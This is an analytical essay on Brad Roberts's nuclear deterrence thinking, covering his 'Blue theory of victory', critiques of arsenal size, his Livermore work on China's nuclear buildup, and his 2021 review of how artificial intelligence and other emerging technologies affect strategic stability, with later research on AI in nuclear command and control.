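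Many Americans disliked using the word "victory" about nuclear weapons. Roberts answered them in the monograph and in a shorter War on the Rocks article, *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*. He told the 2018 audience that he meant "a nuclear theory of victory but not a theory of nuclear victory." He agreed that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war, but he thought Russia and China believed they could win a limited regional war by threatening to escalate, and that Blue needed a way to counter that belief. Some officials preferred "theory of success," which Roberts thought suited national strategy in general but not a war against an enemy who saw the contest as winner-take-all.

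Roberts knew of no official Russian or Chinese document that set out a Red theory, so he pieced it together from military journals, Chinese teaching materials and years of meetings with experts from both countries. He found that it rested on three beliefs: that Russia and China care more about their own regions than the United States does, that they can fight from home while Americans must cross an ocean, and that authoritarian governments can decide quickly and ignore public opinion. A senior Chinese participant once listed what America would have at stake in such a war, including its promise to an ally and its standing with others. The Chinese view was that these were matters of reputation, while China would be fighting over its sovereignty.

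This reconstruction may be tidier than the thinking it describes. According to Krepon, Roberts conceded in the book that the evidence was inferential and spotty, especially for China, but argued that the United States should not wait for more evidence before acting.

### How a war might go

Roberts described a scenario in which Russia seizes part of a small NATO country on the Baltic before American reinforcements can arrive, then threatens heavy losses to anyone who tries to take the land back. NATO would have to accept the loss or start a larger war. If it accepted, Russia would also have shown that the alliance no longer treated an attack on one member as an attack on all.

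Deterrence should start by making that quick seizure look unlikely to work. After 2014 NATO put multinational units on its northern flank, including troops from all three of its nuclear powers. An invader would have to kill soldiers from many countries and might get stuck in a long war. Missile defenses would help by making Russia's threats of small strikes less frightening.

If NATO chose to fight anyway, Russia would try to split it by threatening or striking some members and sparing others. If enough governments dropped out, Washington would have to fight alone or not at all. Roberts proposed moving forces into the threatened countries and having the allies show resolve separately from the United States. The American bombs assigned to allied aircraft would help too, because they commit several governments at once.

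Russia's next targets would be the ports, bases and ships that bring American forces to Europe. Russian military writers describe a "prescribed dosage" of damage, enough to sober the enemy but not to enrage it. In extreme circumstances, the dose might include a small nuclear strike. The United States would then have to escalate or stop short of its aims.

In his 2018 talk, Roberts estimated that Russia had built a force of perhaps 2,000 or more nuclear weapons able to reach Western Europe, and cited public accounts of about 200 American bombs there. He thought 200 was about right, because a war in which more than that exploded would be a major nuclear war, which the strategic forces exist to deter. He worried that if the United States could answer one small nuclear strike only with a strategic attack, Moscow would not believe the threat, because such an attack would invite retaliation against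 the United States. He wanted a credible limited response for each threshold Russia might cross, starting with a single demonstration shot.

In the last stage, with its army or its regime in danger, Russia might make a limited strike on the United States itself. Washington would have to choose between escalating further and giving up while under attack. Roberts relied on American strategic forces to deter such a strike. He also thought it would backfire, because it would give Americans a much larger stake in the war.

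At every stage, Blue would aim to weaken Russian leaders' confidence in their next step. Roberts rejected "escalation control" as a goal because he thought it impossible against a major nuclear power. He left open whether victory would require punishing Russia or only restoring the old border. Punishment might make the peace safer, or it might give Russia a reason to keep fighting.

Roberts called it wishful thinking for Russia to expect that a limited nuclear strike would sober Americans rather than enrage them, yet his own theory assumes that a proportionate American nuclear reply would make Russia see its mistake and stop. He recognized this problem and warned that Red's leaders might also be enraged, or might have expected the reply and be ready to absorb it. The monograph describes the decisions leaders would face more convincingly than it predicts what they would do.

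Roberts changed his theory for a war over Taiwan. China gave nuclear weapons a much smaller role than Russia did and had a policy of not using them first. He thought China was highly unlikely to break that policy even if it were losing, since Taiwan would still be there and China expected its position to improve. He was more concerned that a war with either power would draw American forces from the other region, where the second adversary might see an opportunity. He proposed depending more on allies' own weapons and being more willing to back the exposed region with nuclear deterrence. This was a considerable step for Roberts, who had helped direct a review aimed at reducing the role of nuclear weapons.

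### Too many weapons, or the wrong ones?

Lodal, who had held senior arms control posts at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, thought the book justified too large a force. According to old calculations, 400 weapons exploding on Russian targets would destroy the country's military and economy, and a force of about 1,000 would guarantee that 400 got through. Lodal put the deployed American force at more than twice that size. He argued that a force big enough for Russia would also be enough for North Korea and China, so those countries didn't justify extra weapons. He also thought Western conventional forces could defeat any Russian invasion, so the only remaining purpose of American nuclear weapons was to prevent others from using theirs.

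Roberts's later work contains an answer to the point about conventional forces. He agreed that NATO would probably win a long war, but said Russia planned for a short one, in which it would try to break the alliance's will before American power arrived. His answer on the size of the arsenal is weaker, because his argument about limited strikes concerns which options are available, and the United States could have those options with far fewer weapons.

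Krepon criticized the same weakness. He admired the book and urged supporters of arms control to read it, but found no military reason in it for large numbers of weapons. He also asked how the United States would "win" a limited nuclear war except by raising the stakes, and what would happen then. Roberts's 2020 monograph partly answers this by explaining what winning would mean. Roberts largely accepted Krepon's point about numbers. He told the 2018 audience that people usually judged nuclear spending by the military capabilities it bought and overlooked its part in political strategy. Without the modernization program, he said, the United States would eventually have to withdraw its remaining bombs from Europe, whether or not anyone had decided to.

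The Trump administration applied pressure from the other direction. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review identified a gap in Europe's nuclear deterrent that the 2010 review had not, and proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. Roberts partly agreed, saying that more nuclear weapons would not solve the problem but that "some supplemental low yield capability" would help. This went further than the book, but he had not necessarily reversed his position on new designs, because the submarine warhead was a modified version of an existing one.

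He was less comfortable with the administration's talk of "overmatch," or having so much power that Americans would never face a fair fight. He doubted that Russia, China and North Korea would give up in response, and asked what would keep such a policy from becoming a long arms race. In the monograph he was blunter about officials who said that no enemy would dare to escalate because America could turn its country into a glass parking lot. He wrote that they generally had no answer when asked whether the president or the public would see the ruins as a victory.

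In an April 2019 talk about allies, he said that Russia had increased thirtyfold the number of nuclear and conventional weapons platforms able to strike Europe, according to the host's summary, National Security Forum's *Allies and Alliances in U.S. Security Strategy* (2019). The allies he spoke to doubted America's resolve rather than its military strength or money, and he warned that NATO might not exist in ten years if the American will to lead kept fading. This is a problem for his whole case, because new bombers and missiles cannot reassure an ally who doubts that a president would use them.

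### After New START

The premise that other nuclear powers would not join in reductions has held up best. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor. Lodal had hoped that economic trouble would bring Moscow back to nuclear cooperation, but so far it has not.

The book is also less useful as a guide now that the treaty has ended, because Roberts wrote it to argue against cutting below the treaty's limits and the dispute is now also about whether to exceed them. He approvingly cited earlier presidents' promise that America's nuclear forces would be "second to none." That promise implied a known number of deployed strategic weapons when both countries had equal ceilings, but it could now justify matching whatever Russia builds.

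China has changed more than Roberts expected. In 2020 he still described its "nuclear minimalism" as deeply engrained. By 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. This weakens Lodal's claim that a force built for Russia covers everyone else, since the United States might have to deter both countries at once, a problem that Roberts's center later studied. It also weakens Roberts's own argument that American cuts would tempt Beijing to build up, because Beijing did so while American numbers stayed roughly level. His 2018 explanation, that China was reacting to American missile defenses and conventional weapons, fits the buildup better. A larger arsenal would give Chinese leaders more options if they gave up their no-first-use policy, but it does not prove that they have.

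Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 partly tested the Red theory. Russia tried to seize the country quickly and failed. Its nuclear threats probably helped keep NATO forces out of the war, as Roberts would have predicted, but they did not stop the allies from arming Ukraine. Finland and Sweden joined NATO in response to the invasion. Because Ukraine was not in NATO, the war has not shown whether the alliance would hold together if Russia attacked a member.

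## What has he done at Livermore, and what has he said about artificial intelligence?

Roberts took over CGSR in late April 2015. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Brad Roberts, Ph.D* gives September, but that is probably a mistake, because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published an interview with him after he had been there for three months, when his book was still due out "this fall." He was still director in July 2026, according to the speaker list in the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026), and the laboratory does not appear to have named a successor since.

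His predecessor, Bruce Goodwin, had run the center for two years while also holding a senior post at the laboratory. Roberts told the interviewer that he had come to help "rebuild the bridge between the technical and policy worlds" and to prompt a national discussion of nuclear weapons and deterrence. He thought that since the Cold War the national laboratories had become less able to supply technologies that served the national interest. He hoped that Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, could bring policymakers a coherent technical message.

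### A policy center in a weapons laboratory

Livermore is one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear warheads. The Energy Department funds it, and it has about 9,000 employees and a budget of more than $3.25 billion a year. The Center for Global Security Research, which dates from 1996, is a very small part of the laboratory, and all its work is unclassified. Its publications carry a notice that the laboratory did the work under its Energy Department contract.

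Roberts's job at Livermore is relevant because he and the groups he works with regularly recommend spending more on warheads and the complex that makes them, and Livermore would do some of that work. But he supported nuclear modernization before he had the job, and he testifies to Congress's advisers in a personal capacity.

In 2024 the Center for Global Security Research's *Thrust Areas* listed five subjects: rivalry among the major powers, new regional challengers, the combination of nuclear and other means of deterrence, long-term competition, and cooperation to reduce nuclear dangers. Artificial intelligence was not a separate subject. The center had eighteen leaders and fellows at the laboratory. Its outside fellows included Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the Obama administration, and Christopher Ford, who ran nonproliferation policy at the State Department under Trump.

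Much of the center's work consists of workshops. The staff prepare an annotated reading list, specialists from government, the armed services, universities and allied countries discuss the topic for a day or two, and junior researchers often help write a summary. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Cheesman and colleagues, 2025), a set of readings for a December 2025 workshop, covers whether the United States was gaining or losing ground to China and Russia, and where it could accept more risk. The center also runs a yearly symposium with Los Alamos, which was held for the nineteenth time in May 2025 (Hoell, Wesson and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic Weapons in the 21st Century*).

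The Center for Global Security Research (2024) did not attribute any remarks in its summary of the 2023 symposium. Such summaries show which arguments specialists are making, but they are not evidence of what Roberts thinks. His own views are in the papers and testimony under his name.

### China: from "as yet, none" to more warheads

Much of Roberts's own work at Livermore has been about China. He had helped found and lead an unofficial nuclear dialogue between American and Chinese experts, which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded for fifteen years at a cost of about $5 million. The agency ended its funding in 2019, after Chinese participation declined and the Chinese government still would not agree to official talks. In September 2020, the Center for Global Security Research brought a dozen experts from each country together online to take stock.

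On June 10, 2021, Roberts testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress. He said people were using "modernization" to describe three different changes in China's nuclear forces. First, China was replacing old weapons with better ones, which he thought mattered little to the United States. Second, it was diversifying, by moving from a force that relied on land-based missiles to a full triad and by developing nuclear weapons for use in its own region. Third, it was increasing the number of its weapons. He said that together these changes would make China more confident in taking risks and make it riskier for the United States to defend its interests over Taiwan.

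Roberts thought the evidence allowed two explanations of China's buildup. China might be reacting to American missile defenses and conventional weapons, as he had argued in 2018, and still be following its no-first-use policy. Or President Xi Jinping might want a larger force for political reasons, because he thought a leading world power should have one. Roberts did not choose between them. He said China might not have decided how many weapons were enough, in which case there was no number for American intelligence to discover.

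When asked what changes the United States might need to make to its nuclear forces, he answered, "as yet, none." Russia still had a much larger and more varied arsenal and a unique capacity to produce more, so it still determined what forces the United States needed. He did not want cuts either, and asked Congress to keep funding the existing modernization program and to oppose "minimum deterrence," the idea that a very small number of weapons is enough.

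He was pessimistic about arms control and saw no way for Washington and Moscow to jointly bring Beijing into talks. He thought American officials had explained why talks would be good for the United States, but had explained less well how China would benefit. The officials wanted to reduce nuclear risks, while China wanted the United States to face more nuclear risk, presumably because that might keep the Americans out of a war.

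China did want a formal American statement that the two countries were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. Roberts said that the United States accepted this in practice but had never said so, partly because it feared that both Beijing and Tokyo would see a statement as appeasement. Such a statement might slow China's buildup, make no difference, or come too late to be believed. Roberts and his cochairmen had left much the same question open in 2000.

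Within weeks of the hearing, independent researchers studying satellite images reported the first of three large fields of missile silos under construction in China. Roberts chaired a study group at the request of Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, who wanted new thinking about what the buildup meant for deterrence. The Washington Times (2023) described the group's 71-page report, *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer*, at length. The group had eighteen members from both parties. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Should Consider Expanding Nuclear Arsenal to Cope with China and Russia*, they included General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and two officials from Trump's first Pentagon, Elbridge Colby and Robert Soofer.

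The group expected China to have more than 1,300 strategic warheads by 2036. It projected 390 long-range missiles in silos and another 132 on mobile launchers. It also expected the number of shorter-range nuclear missiles to grow from 224 to 450, which would give China new options for limited nuclear strikes. The group was at least as worried that China and Russia would act together, or that one would take advantage of an American war with the other. It judged American forces "only marginally sufficient" for current needs and less adequate for future ones.

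ExecutiveGov's *LLNL Center for Global Security Research’s Study Calls for Changes* counted about sixty recommendations. The main ones were to:

- prepare to deploy more warheads and bombs from the reserve, including by putting back warheads that the United States had taken off its missiles under New START;
- build the nuclear sea-launched cruise missile that the Biden administration had decided against;
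- have the F-35 fighter ready to carry nuclear bombs by 2024, and buy a significant number of new B-21 bombers;
- look seriously at putting some of the new Sentinel land-based missiles on trucks, which would normally stay in their garrisons.

With mobile missiles, a president would be under less pressure to launch on warning of an attack, and the country would have a backup if an enemy learned to find its submarines. But the United States planned mobile missiles during the Cold War and gave them up because basing them on American territory was too unpopular.

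The group also criticized Biden for keeping the 2010 review's goal of reducing the role of nuclear weapons, which it thought Russia and China might see as a sign of decline.

In a June 2023 talk about the report, Roberts gave more attention to politics. SMA's *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer* (2023), a summary from a research program that serves the Pentagon, reports that he argued for better relations with the future leaders of Russia and China, which might make arms control possible again. He also wanted the United States to be ready in case either country suddenly began mass-producing missiles.

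### How many warheads does a second peer require?

Lynn Rusten, who had handled arms control on Obama's National Security Council staff, told the magazine that the American arsenal would never equal Russia's and China's combined if China's grew as predicted. Rusten said Russia would match any American increase and China would take account of it. Rusten preferred to keep mutual limits with Russia, perhaps show some restraint, and keep pressing China to talk. Rusten's argument is a good objection to counting warheads, though the group's case did not require the United States to match the combined total. Rusten's alternative has also become harder, because New START has expired and China has kept refusing to discuss limits.

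Much of the argument depends on what the United States targets. Current strategy requires it to be able to strike an enemy's nuclear forces, which strategists call counterforce, so every new silo in China is another target. Assigning two warheads to each of the 390 silos would take 780, about half of what New START allowed, before planners assigned any to Russia. If the United States targeted something else, such as industry or conventional forces, the number of warheads it needed would not rise with the number of silos. The study group acknowledged that a second nuclear peer would reopen the debate about counterforce. Roberts later edited a volume on the subject, which the center published in 2025.

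Mount, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Two Nuclear Peer Debate*, questioned the premise. Adam Mount found that having two nuclear adversaries does not necessarily create a new kind of problem for deterrence, and that the usual account misdescribes both the danger and the options. Hans Kristensen, who estimated both countries' forces up to 2035, argued that China should not count as America's nuclear peer. The four contributors wrote separately and did not endorse one another's conclusions. One of them, John Warden, who had joined Roberts's center by the end of that year, wrote about how far China and Russia might cooperate. He argued that American planning would depend on what officials expected of the two countries as well as on the size of China's arsenal. That seems right, and it is also the hardest part of the study group's case to check.

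The Wilson Center's *Dr. Brad Roberts* lists the United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025) among Roberts's publications. It is the unanimous report of a bipartisan group, so it shows what he was prepared to support rather than what he would have written alone. The group recommended that the Pentagon prepare to put warheads back on its missiles and go ahead if the limits of New START lapsed, which they did a year later. Adding warheads to land-based missiles would reverse one of the 2010 review's decisions.

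The group defined strategic stability more broadly than the Cold War criteria did. In its definition, two rivals that could destroy each other are in a stable relationship when their political relations and military balance give them neither a compelling need nor a workable opportunity to use force against each other's vital interests. A new weapon can therefore upset stability by creating an opportunity to use force, even if nobody wants a war. The usual worry about artificial intelligence is that it could create such an opportunity.

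### The 2021 review of new technologies

Roberts's fullest treatment of artificial intelligence is in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (2021), which reviews research on AI and other new military technologies, such as cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. He wrote it for a joint project with the European Leadership Network, a London-based security policy group, drawing on a bibliography that seven colleagues at the center had compiled.

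They used English-language work available at the end of 2020, mostly from American and European universities and think tanks. One outside catalogue already had nearly 300 items, so Roberts used only a selection. When he found nothing in print on a question, he sometimes used points from the center's workshops.

He sorted the claims by whether the technology would have its effect in peacetime, in a crisis or in war. Within these periods he identified fourteen possible effects, such as making it harder to consult allies or more tempting to strike first, and collected the main claims about each. Many of the claims came in opposing pairs.

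| Effect on | One claim | A contrary claim |
|---|---|---|
| Striking first | Better targeting makes it more tempting | Forces that survive better make it less tempting |
| Using nuclear weapons | More likely, because conventional and nuclear systems are entangled | Less likely, because leaders have more non-nuclear options |
| Reading an enemy in a crisis | Harder, because states can act covertly | Easier, because sensors reveal more |
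| Checking compliance with treaties | Easier, because more is visible | Harder, because there is more room to cheat |

Roberts found that "essentially every hypothesis" about disruption had produced a counter-hypothesis. He doubted that anyone could settle these debates soon, because the work was speculative and there was little real data. Many authors assumed that a technology was destabilizing without showing it, and they rarely said when the technology would be ready. Most studied one technology at a time, although a leader in a crisis would have to deal with several at once. Few authors had experience making such decisions in government. They wrote much more about how wars escalate than about how to end them.

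The new technologies are developing at different speeds, so he rejected the pessimistic view that they would arrive together and overwhelm everyone. He also rejected the optimistic view that the great powers would see the danger and hold back, because none of them can risk standing aside if that would leave it badly exposed. He expected the advantage in war to go to whoever was best prepared to combine the technologies, and hoped that governments would accept limits once they saw that no lead would last.

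### A claim about artificial intelligence

The literature he quoted on artificial intelligence was also divided. Zachary Davis, a colleague at the center, had written in 2019 that machine learning would help intelligence analysts combine information from many sources, and that better-informed decisions would be good for stability. James Johnson feared the technology would tempt leaders to act with confidence when they should be cautious. Erik Lin-Greenberg thought it could leave allies too little time to agree on the use of force.

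Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson made the claim that matters most for nuclear deterrence in War on the Rocks in 2019. They argued that artificial intelligence would only modestly improve a country's ability to find missiles and submarines. "Inherent technological limitations" would, for the foreseeable future, keep it from becoming good enough to let one country destroy another's whole nuclear force in a first strike, as some people feared.

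Roberts used the passage to illustrate the view that new technology would do little to change deterrence between large nuclear powers. In the same part of the paper he quoted Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who had argued that accurate weapons had largely defeated hardened silos and that remote sensing was making it harder to hide. He did not examine the technical evidence on either side. His conclusions were closer to Loss and Johnson's, though he was considering all the new technologies together. He thought they would probably have only a "marginal" effect on whether a crisis turned nuclear, because none promised "complete success" in destroying an enemy's ability to retaliate.

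This is a strong argument against a deliberate first strike, since an attacker that destroyed 95 percent of 1,500 warheads would still face 75. It is less convincing about a country that fears it is about to lose its weapons. In another paper Roberts quoted, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argue that the more a state doubts it could retaliate, the more attractive it may find autonomous systems, even though automation is brittle. The technology does not have to work perfectly for that to happen, because the weaker side only has to worry that it might. Roberts agreed that new technologies would make crises less stable, but he did not explain why so little of that instability would affect the decision to use nuclear weapons.

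Artificial intelligence has also improved greatly since 2019, so the technical premise about its inherent limits needs new support. But finding a submarine still depends on what sensors can detect in the ocean, and better software cannot recover a signal that they did not pick up.

### Since 2021

Roberts seems to have published nothing specifically about artificial intelligence since then. He did not mention it in his opening or written statements to the commission in June 2021, and none of the recent publications on the Wilson Center's list has it in the title. Any public statements he made on the subject from 2023 to 2026 are very hard to find.

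His center has done more. In 2022, colleagues there produced a report on nuclear decision-making. In January 2024, the center held a two-day workshop for more than fifty people on what artificial intelligence could do for national security, the armed forces and the economy. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the workshop. Roberts did not co-write it.

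Later writers have focused more on nuclear command and control, the people and systems that warn of an attack, advise the president and transmit orders. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that artificial intelligence will enter these systems over the next decade. The US Air Force alone has more than a hundred of them, and many other military networks feed into them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says that artificial intelligence could, for example, give leaders more time to decide by analyzing satellite and radar data faster, but could also set off an arms race by enabling one country to track another's forces.

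Opinion on combining artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons may have become more pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a chatbot search for work on the subject published since 2022, which found several hundred items, most of them negative. The search left out articles by the US military and work on arms control verification, which are more likely to be favorable, so the result probably exaggerates the pessimism.

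Some researchers have taken up the problem Roberts noticed, that people were studying each technology separately. Lin (2025) wrote *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides, for a conference of the Pugwash movement, which brings scientists together to discuss nuclear dangers. Lin argued that the effects of artificial intelligence depend on whether a country's forces can survive an attack, who has authority to launch them, and what its doctrine is. Conventional forces that use artificial intelligence could also set off an escalation to nuclear war. Lin warned that a promise to keep a "human in the loop" does not ensure that the human will exercise proper judgment. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied technology from commercial companies and again found opposing effects, including new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces and more reliable warning of an attack.

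The disagreement over first strikes continues. In June 2026 War on the Rocks asked Scharre and Depp to revisit, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), their argument from two years earlier that artificial intelligence brought both risks and opportunities to the nuclear chain of command. The same month the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warned that a large lead in artificial intelligence could put deterrence at risk, a much more alarming conclusion than the one Roberts reached in 2021.

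*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, challenges Roberts's wider program. It argues that artificial intelligence threatens the assumptions behind the whole American defense program, which "cannot by itself preserve national security." Roberts had urged Congress in 2021 to keep funding the nuclear part of that program. Cook and Pruet also want to shore up the older systems, but they think the country needs entirely new kinds of defense too, and that the weapons laboratories should start adapting immediately.
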